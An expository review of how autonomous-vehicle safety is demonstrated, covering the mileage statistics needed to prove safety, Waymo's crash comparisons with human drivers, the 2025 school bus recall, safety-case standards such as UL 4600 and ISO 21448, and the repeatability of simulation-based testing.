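Suppose a vehicle has crashes of some kind at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a clean run so long that a vehicle with rate r would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) = 1 − C gives

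n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the vehicle must drive about three times the average distance between events at the benchmark rate.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

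These distances are minimums. If one death occurs during testing, the distance needed to assess the death rate rises to about 435 million miles, or about 578 million if two occur. Driving the minimum distance without incident shows only that the vehicle is no worse than the benchmark.

Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because the number of deaths varies by chance. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 54 deaths, and vehicles that were 20 per cent safer would cause about 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about 6.6 (its square root), so the gap of 11 is only just large enough for 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the test would detect the improvement only half the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles.

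| Human benchmark per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show the vehicle is no worse | Miles needed to show it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that establishing a smaller improvement, a 5 per cent reduction in deaths, would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, which remains true. But Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time, and its successor, Waymo, has now driven about 200 times as far without a human driver. The reductions Waymo reports are also much larger than 20 per cent, and larger reductions take fewer miles to establish.

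### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's largest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 92 per cent for pedestrians, 82 per cent each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 per cent at intersections.

The company has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles,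 and dividing human crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo's vehicles were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, compared with 1,024 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That is 82 per cent fewer (95 per cent interval about 79 to 85). They were in about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with about 437 expected, which is also 82 per cent fewer (interval 77 to 85). Waymo shows its own intervals only as bars on graphs, so the ones here and in the table are calculated from the counts. They treat the human figures as exact and so leave out any error in the benchmark.

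| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98) |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92) |

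The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes. This is expected if most of them involve someone running into a Waymo, since a vehicle can do little to prevent that.

Insurance claims give similar results and do not depend on what the police record. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily-injury claims 92 per cent lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

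### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone, so it counts them together with serious-injury crashes. By June 2026 this category contained about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected, a reduction of 95 per cent (interval 85 to 99). The count could still rise, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms how serious it was. It lists crashes without a report as unknown.

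The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not meet their test, which requires driving that distance without a death. The test is also based on a national death rate that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

The best independent evidence on deaths covers a shorter distance, about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes in those miles. In the same places and years, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 involvements on average, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

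Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and share the weaknesses of simulated tests.

### Independent analyses and other operators

The same IIHS study is the strongest outside check on Waymo's figures, although it is still a preprint. Federal rules required operators to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that 22 per cent were at least possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

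Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco estimate is based on 25 crashes, and its interval runs from about 4 to 58 per cent lower. In Austin the rate was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few for the figure to be useful. The same is true of the three crashes involving cyclists, for which Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

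The two studies estimate the human injury rate very differently. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.49. In San Francisco they are 6.71 and 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusted for unreported injuries and gave more weight to busy districts, while IIHS made no such adjustment and used the whole urban area. But IIHS also excluded many of Waymo's minor crashes, and both studies find a reduction of just over 80 per cent. The agreement between such different methods is reassuring, though the rate for a single city is not very reliable.

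Both studies also depend on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports. The results in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) are a reason to be careful with the reports' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model that read only the operators' descriptions identified 7 of them.

Other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS judged 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles to be possibly reportable, but the number of miles those fleets drove is unknown. Jang avoided this problem by studying the kinds of crashes that occur instead of their frequency. Each rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so for human drivers the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. For driverless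 vehicles it was 0.12 (0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit another car about once for every eight times another car hit them. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, but the interval was wider (0 to 0.45).

A vehicle that brakes abruptly could also have a low ratio, because other drivers would hit it more often. The IIHS results make this explanation unlikely for Waymo, since other drivers ran into its vehicles 40 per cent less often per mile than into human-driven ones (interval from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more).

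### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says that being safer than humans is better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. The Governors Highway Safety Association makes the opposite complaint, that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

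Waymo would like to compare its vehicles with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The Swiss Re study offers a partial answer by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the newest cars. The reductions were 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury, only slightly smaller than against all drivers. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction compared with them would still be about 64 per cent.

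Some of the benefit comes from cars with nobody inside to be hurt. IIHS found no occupants in 48 per cent of the driverless Waymos in possibly reportable crashes. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of human ones. Among occupied driverless vehicles the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen as much as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence that the vehicles avoid serious collisions, but it does not establish how safe a passenger is.

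A restricted ODD limits what the record can support. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark makes the comparison fairer but provides no evidence about freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Even a perfect record on surface streets would not have revealed this fault.

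A Waymo vehicle can also request information from remote staff when it meets an unusual situation, so its crash rate measures the vehicles and the staff together. This matters little to a pedestrian who wants to know how dangerous the service is today, but it matters more for predictions, because the same software might do worse if each worker had more vehicles to assist. Waymo cites an independent audit which found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The federal crash database can't settle the matter, because it does not distinguish between remote advice and remote driving.

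### Whether old miles count for new software

The mileage formula assumes that the crash rate stays the same, but developers update their software many times a year. Waymo pools all its driverless miles across several generations of software and hardware. It argues that safety researchers have long grouped different versions of a technology, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. It also points out that recent miles make up most of the total.

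An earlier edition of the comparison covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025 and about 122 injury crashes, or 0.71 per million miles. The next 100 million miles added about 61, or 0.61 per million. The rate of crashes with airbag deployments rose from 0.28 to 0.32 per million miles. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, although the later edition includes Atlanta for the first time. By this rough check, the record held up through six months of software updates, but that is only indirect evidence about how safe the next update will be.

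Bayesian methods start from an estimate and revise it as evidence arrives, so engineers can use old results without treating them as fully valid. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) estimate the chance of failure after t failure-free tests as 1/(2 + t). They divide driving into types of situation and weight the estimate for each type by how often that type occurs.

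Suppose a vehicle has passed 998 tests in ordinary traffic and 8 at roundabouts. If roundabouts make up 5 per cent of situations, the estimated chance of failure is 0.95/1,000 + 0.05/10, or about 0.6 per cent. In a city where they make up 20 per cent, it rises to about 2.1 per cent. The software is the same, but the vehicle encounters more roundabouts, where it has been tested least, so engineers know to add tests there. This calculation helps when the ODD expands. It does not solve the problem of software updates, because Haensel and colleagues assume unchanged software and require a new test run for each version.

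An analyst can carry evidence across an update by counting each old mile as a fraction of a new one. If a new release had 3 injury crashes in its first 2 million miles, those miles alone would suggest a rate of 1.5 per million. Counting the 170.7 million older miles in full would lower the estimate to 0.72, while counting each as a hundredth of a mile would give 1.14. Insurers use a similar method, called credibility weighting, to combine a customer's own record with a broader estimate.

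The formula can't determine the right fraction, which depends on how much the update changed the vehicle's behaviour. An engineer might find a high value easier to defend after a small correction to a modular planner than after retraining an end-to-end model. People who want to judge vehicles by their record alone therefore need some evidence about the software, at least after each significant update.

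Developers can also release an update in stages, installing it on a few vehicles first and extending it to more if nothing goes wrong. By the mileage formula, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that the new release is no worse than Waymo's human benchmark. Showing that it is no worse than the previous release takes many more miles. If an update doubled the rate from 0.67 to 1.34 injury crashes per million miles, developers would need roughly 12 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in three or four weeks, but a twentieth of the fleet would need more than a year. Staged release limits the harm from a serious fault, and it works better if engineers also watch for more frequent events, such as hard braking or traffic violations.

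### A merge passed by luck

Li, Sifakis and colleagues object that many of the miles driven test nothing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an ego vehicle that joins a main road and ignores an arriving car, with both moving at constant speed. The two can collide only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same time.

The ego vehicle starts x_e from the merge point at speed v_e, so it is in this zone from (x_e − d)/v_e to (x_e + d)/v_e seconds after the start. The same expression applies to the arriving car, with x_a and v_a. The two periods overlap only if

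|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a

At equal speeds this reduces to |x_e − x_a| ≤ 2d. With d = 5 metres, the careless vehicle avoids a collision whenever the two distances differ by more than 10 metres. If it starts 50 metres from the merge and the other car is equally likely to start anywhere within 100 metres of the merge, the careless vehicle avoids a collision 80 per cent of the time without reacting to anything.

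Li's group therefore considers crashes per mile a potentially superficial measure, and would rather know how many conflicts a vehicle met and how it handled them. This is a strong objection to a bare mileage total, but a weaker one to a comparison with human drivers, who also cover many easy miles and merge safely by luck. A vehicle that ignored other cars would hit one in one out of every five merges of this kind, and its operator would soon find out. The objection is strongest for situations so rare that even a large fleet seldom meets them in their dangerous form.

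### The school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to stop for such buses.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced it. On 22 September a vehicle slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo identified the event through its fleet monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

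Waymo had updated all the affected vehicles by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). On 10 December it notified the regulator of a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings. The Austin school district said at least five of them happened after Waymo said it had updated its software, as *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* reports. By early January the district's count was 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

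Another school bus incident occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after every recalled vehicle had received the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating but has not yet determined the cause, so the same fault may or may not be responsible.

Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it also said its vehicles had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. This is compatible with the recall because stopped school buses are a tiny part of city driving, and passing one affects the crash rate only if the car hits someone.

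A software fault like this one can also cause thousands of vehicles to make the same mistake, whereas one driver who ignores a stop arm doesn't affect what other drivers do. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they may be too narrow for a fleet with a shared fault.

Traffic law provides a clear test oracle here, so testers can count a violation as a failure even if no child is hurt. Twenty violations in one school district were ample evidence of a fault that the injury figures could not have revealed.

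## The case for a structured safety argument

Advocates of safety cases argue that no single test or statistic can show whether an ADS is safe enough. Nobody could have found Waymo's school bus fault from its injury figures, for example, or used school bus tests to measure how often its vehicles hit other cars. Advocates therefore want developers to state exactly what they claim about a vehicle, link each claim to evidence, and keep checking the claims once the vehicle is in service.

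Waymo's safety staff explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) that other industries used such arguments first, often after disasters. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues add that nobody can yet combine the risks from every source into one number. Waymo therefore compares the results of many methods, partly by judgement.

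### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim in a safety argument is usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers cannot test this directly, so they divide it into narrower claims, and keep dividing until a test result, an analysis or a monitoring record can support each one. Many draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. Besides collecting test reports, developers must show how each document supports a claim, and the claims hold only in a stated context, according to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025).

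The assumptions behind a safety case can fail after release. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) describes safety performance indicators, which compare measurements with thresholds to show when part of a safety case is wrong.

Take the claim that a vehicle yields to pedestrians at night on streets with a 50 km/h limit. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it travels 6.9 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 24.1 metres to stop, or 31 metres in total. With a small margin, it must detect pedestrians from 35 metres away. The claim then rests on four narrower ones:

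| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Indicator in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception reports visible pedestrians at 35 m or more | Labelled recordings of night drives, track tests with dark clothing | Street lighting is as good as in the test areas | Share of pedestrians reported late |
| The planner yields to people who are crossing or about to cross | Simulated scenarios, track tests | Pedestrians move about as fast as in the tests | How often a pedestrian has to stop or step back |
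| Braking starts within 0.5 s | Timing measurements on the vehicle's computers | Processors are no busier than in the tests | Share of longer delays |
| The vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² | Brake tests on wet roads | No ice, tyres in good condition | Braking achieved in hard stops |

Writing the argument down shows that the four claims are not enough. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead was not visible at 35 metres, so the vehicle would hit the pedestrian even if all four claims were true. The developer needs a fifth claim, that the vehicle slows down where someone may be hidden. With the same reaction time and braking, it can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 33 km/h or less.

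Suppose the developer accepts late detection of one pedestrian in 1,000. By the formula for crash-free miles, about 3,000 encounters without a late detection would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. After release, a fleet that meets 20,000 pedestrians a month at night should detect no more than about 20 of them late. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a month with 35 or more late detections would occur by chance only about once in 700 months. Engineers could investigate such a month without waiting for a crash, and might find that the fleet has expanded into suburbs with fewer street lamps, where the lighting assumption is false. They would have to collect new detection evidence or restrict the ODD, but the brake tests would still be valid.

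This indicator misses pedestrians whom perception never detects, because they do not appear in the log. To find these cases, engineers have to check a sample of the recordings by other means, such as human review.

With an end-to-end model, accurate decoded detections would not be enough to support the first claim, so the developer has to rely more on whole-vehicle tests or a separate checker.

### What UL 4600 and ISO 21448 ask for

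UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It does not require any particular technology. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* when the first edition came out in 2020. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets requirements for building and evaluating the safety argument. This edition extended the standard to lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

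The argument has to cover everything the vehicle's safety depends on, including infrastructure and support services. The standard lists topics to consider, but design teams are expected to add their own. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. Faults in electronics and software fall under ISO 26262. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The standard calls the system's weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In the night-time example, the detector's short range in the dark would be a functional insufficiency, and a person in black clothes on an unlit street would be the triggering condition. A specification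 that omits people pushing bicycles would be a different kind of insufficiency.

Under the standard, developers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, look for insufficiencies and their triggers, and change the design where necessary. They then evaluate the remaining risk in both known and undiscovered hazardous scenarios. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring after release.

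In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, an acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk, for example one accident per X kilometres. A validation target specifies the evidence needed to show that the criterion is met, for example Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples leave X and Y open, so two developers can follow the same process and accept different risks. A second edition was still a working draft in July 2026, according to the standard's project page.

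### How nine practitioners judge their evidence

Song and colleagues' July 2026 interviews with nine practitioners illustrate how engineers assemble this evidence. The practitioners worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, and had 2 to 12 years' experience with autonomous driving. Each interview lasted about an hour.

Practitioners adapt their test plans to the driving task, the ODD, the available data and the maturity of the software. Parking, for example, needs different scenarios from motorway driving. One practitioner starts from the objective to be demonstrated and works back to the evidence needed, much as in a safety case. Practitioners move several tests to simulation because physical testing is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, but software simulation cannot expose hardware failures or real delays.

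Eight of the nine described testing in stages, first with a model of the software, then with the real software, the real hardware and finally the whole vehicle. Faults are easier to isolate in the early stages, while the later ones show whether the parts work together. Teams return to earlier stages when the software or the scenarios change.

Practitioners decide when they have tested enough by combining requirements set in advance, coverage measures, mileage and experience. Two consider testing sufficient once they have enough driving data and the vehicle keeps behaving as expected. One of them described releasing in phases, each with a mileage target. Two others acknowledged that time and resources affect how much they test. Another treats official certification scenarios as the minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard.

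Song and colleagues identified 13 challenges and put them in four groups:

| Group | Main difficulties | Responses that practitioners described |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Rare situations are missing, generated scenes may be unrealistic, and databases are less varied than real traffic | Add recorded drives and AI-generated scenarios |
| Fidelity of simulation and deployment | Simulated sensors and materials differ from real ones, perception is hard to test, and models may behave differently once installed in a vehicle | Use more realistic simulation and retest converted models |
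| Test execution and observability | Systems are unstable, some failures cannot be reproduced, logs are incomplete, and time and equipment are short | Upload logs to the cloud and access vehicles remotely |
| Assurance and decisions | Nobody has defined "safe enough", arguments for learned systems have gaps, and companies share few comparable results | Agree on common standards and benchmarks |

The practitioners knew of no generally effective way to deal with failures they cannot reproduce, to set acceptance criteria, or to argue that learned systems are safe. One described critical failures that occur only occasionally and require testers, system owners and suppliers to investigate. Such a failure means that at least one claim in the safety case is false, but it doesn't reveal which.

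One practitioner who already used GSN still found it difficult to set acceptance criteria at the top of the argument. Deciding what counts as safe enough may involve ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. For learned systems, two practitioners had difficulty lower in the argument, where they found it hard to justify their choice of scenarios, the fidelity of their simulations and the behaviour of models they could not interpret. More testing alone would not solve any of these problems.

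The study relies on what nine interviewees said about their work, and the researchers did not inspect test records. Seven of the interviewees came from the researchers' existing contacts. The researchers also propose a six-stage testing process based on the answers, but no company has yet evaluated it as a whole.

### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case describes particular software in a particular ODD, and developers keep changing both. Many software companies release small changes often, monitor how the changes perform and use the data for the next release. Nouri and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to combine this practice with safety work. They grouped the difficulties into 11 clusters and suggested that the safety case may be the hardest part.

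One publication in the review estimates that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks, and longer for new features or a larger ODD. The developer AutoX reported that efficient testing tools let it update its software within two days. At those rates, a company could spend much longer revising its safety case than updating its software.

The analysis behind the argument can be slower still. Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed eight automotive experts for *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (2022) and found that a hazard analysis takes several weeks to months. Even a small change to the speed range can require revising the analysis. Companies may therefore collect several changes and analyse them together, which delays both the improvements and the road data that engineers need for the next version.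 Independent assessors add to the delay if they start only when the other work is nearly finished.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes one remedy, which is to write the argument alongside the design. Another is to divide the safety case into modules linked by contracts that specify what each component must do for the others. In the night-time example, the contract might require perception to report pedestrians at 35 metres, with no more than one pedestrian in 1,000 reported late. If a new perception network meets the same requirement, engineers can keep the existing evidence for the planner and the brakes.

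This works only if the contract includes everything the planner depends on. Suppose the new network detects pedestrians early enough, but their reported positions jump about more than before. If the contract does not limit such jumps, nobody will know to retest the planner. End-to-end models benefit less from contracts, because retraining can change perception and planning together.

Developers can run new software in "shadow mode", where it processes live sensor data and plans a path without controlling the vehicle. This provides evidence from real roads before release, although it cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the new path. Tools that link claims to requirements and tests can list the parts of the argument that a change affects, but engineers still have to review the result.

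None of the publications in the review disputed any of the proposed solutions. That is weak evidence that the solutions work, since Nouri and colleagues also call for more research into how effective they are.

### Persuasive arguments with weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a company can write one to persuade readers that its vehicle is safe. Its staff want to release the vehicle, so they may look for evidence that supports this claim and neglect evidence against it. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern in their 2023 paper and attribute it to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson.

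A clearly structured safety argument can still rest on weak evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can help reviewers notice a claim with no evidence under it, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. In an experiment cited in Nouri and colleagues' review, researchers had GPT-4 write safety cases for a machine-learning function and gave it an A for its ability to work with GSN. If a language model can write a well-formed safety argument without testing a car, the argument's form is poor evidence that the car is safe.

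Supporters of safety cases reply that independent assessors can examine the argument, that publication exposes it to criticism, and that measured indicators can prove it wrong. Assessors can also test the argument by trying to build the opposite case, that the vehicle is unsafe. Waymo has adopted independent assessment, publication and measured indicators to some extent, so its safety case is a good test of these safeguards.

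### Waymo's safety case as a test

Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, from its driving behaviour, and from operations such as remote assistance and maintenance. Its staff assess whether the safety argument is sound, whether the evidence is credible and whether the company follows the methods described. But Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 publication "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not include the safety case.

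The 2025 paper describes twelve criteria for approving a release, and several of them apply to pedestrians at night. For one, Waymo compares the software with a reference model, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, in conflicts that other road users start. For another, it predicts crash rates from real and simulated events and compares them with human rates. For a third, it reviews notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists found by all the other methods. Waymo also tracks how often it discovers new scenarios that could cause serious injuries, which gives some idea of how many remain unknown.

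This overlap is a strength because one method may catch what another misses. Waymo (2025) says no other company had published this much detail about its safety processes. However, the paper leaves out the targets, so an outsider can see that Waymo measures encounters with pedestrians but not how many failures it would tolerate.

Waymo's twelve published criteria don't allow anyone outside the company to tell why its testing didn't prevent the school bus fault. One criterion requires Waymo to turn traffic laws into testable requirements, reach minimum scores in groups of scenarios and compare predicted violations with targets. Waymo published this criterion in May 2025, about three months before it released the faulty software. The tests may have lacked the right scenario, or the targets may have been too lenient.

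Monitoring in service caught a violation, but Waymo then took eight weeks to update all the affected vehicles. The company has to act quickly on an indicator for it to protect people.

In November 2025, the month it completed that update, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and concluded that the programme followed industry guidance and an international standard for assurance cases. The audit covered Waymo's processes for managing and assessing the safety case, and the announcement does not mention any check that a particular release had met its targets. A sound process can still approve a faulty release, so the school bus fault does not contradict the audit's findings, but passengers can infer little from the audit about the software driving their car.

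Indicators that outsiders can measure are harder for a company to present selectively. Austin's school district, for example, could count illegal passings without access to Waymo's safety case.

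## Whether simulated tests are repeatable and carry over to the road

All five approaches rely on simulation. Lee's colleagues used it to test automated parking, and Li's group used it to place an arriving car close to the distance at which a merge becomes unsafe. Waymo has a long driving record, but it still reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation because they are too rare to study on the road alone. A tester can simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van a thousand times, a little later each time, without endangering anyone.

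Simulated tests are good evidence only if repeated runs agree and the result holds on the road. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, use "precision" for how closely repeated runs agree and "accuracy" for how closely their average matches the real world. A simulator in which a car always stops in 20 metres is precise, but inaccurate if the real car needs 25.

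### From a description to a verdict

To test the case of the pedestrian and the van, an engineer specifies the road, the weather, the van's position, the speeds of the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk. The simulator builds this scene and then repeats a cycle. It generates sensor data, the driving software returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second (a twentieth, by default, in the open-source simulator Carla). The result is a trace, a list of positions and speeds with their times.

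The test oracle then has to turn the trace into a verdict. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) write their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. In this logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and either can have a time limit.

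Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, fail a vehicle in a similar pedestrian test if it comes within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. With d for the distance in metres and v for the vehicle's speed, the requirement is

□ (d ≥ 1 ∨ v = 0)

which means that at every moment the vehicle is at least a metre away or stationary. A vehicle that stops a few centimetres short of the pedestrian fails, because it was still moving when d dropped below 1.

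Engineers can write requirements for single components in the same way. One of Tuncali and colleagues' examples is that perception should correctly classify a road user within one second of the lidar being able to see it:

□ (visible → ◇[0,1] classified)

If a run violates both formulas, the late classification may explain the near miss.

A formula can also give a margin. For the simpler requirement □ (d ≥ 1), the margin is the smallest value of d − 1 in the trace. A closest approach of 1.3 metres gives +0.3, and one of 0.4 metres gives −0.6. A search program can then adjust the scenario to reduce the margin, which usually finds failures faster than trying scenarios at random.

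The second formula is also true if the pedestrian never becomes visible, so driving software could pass this test on an empty road. This is a practical problem because Carla does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in a scene, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). Adding ◇ visible, which requires the pedestrian to become visible at some point, would expose such passes.

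### Why identical runs differ

Carla runs on a game engine, which alternates between moving objects (physics) and drawing them (rendering). Games often set the length of each physics step to the time the last frame took to draw, so a busy computer takes longer steps and calculates slightly different paths. Testers can prevent this by keeping the step length constant. The order in which the operating system runs the engine's threads is harder to control. A different order can change the last digits of a car's position because of rounding, as with neural networks.

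Chance and colleagues measured how much repeated runs varied in the Carla simulator with a fixed time step. They ran six scenarios at a T-junction 1,000 times each, with cars and pedestrians following set routes, and loaded the processors with other work to varying degrees. They set a limit of 1 centimetre on the standard deviation of any position. The largest standard deviation was 3 centimetres when two cars passed without touching, and 59 centimetres after a car hit a pedestrian. Scenes with only pedestrians hardly varied. All six scenarios met the limit when the load was at or below about 75 per cent and the team excluded everything after a collision.

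These runs contained no driving software that could react to the differences. With such software, a difference of a centimetre can change the outcome. In one Carla scenario from a later study, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in, which led to a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind, which led to a milder one.

Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by about 10 centimetres or more. At that rate, a tester who ran the scenario 100 times would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such deviation.

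### How many tests are flaky

Published rates of flaky tests range from under 1 to 74 per cent. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) reports 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what counted as a failure. The team measured these rates while building SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts which tests are worth running. Amini, Naseri and Nejati ran random tests ten times each in five set-ups. Their paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), reports much higher rates in some of them.

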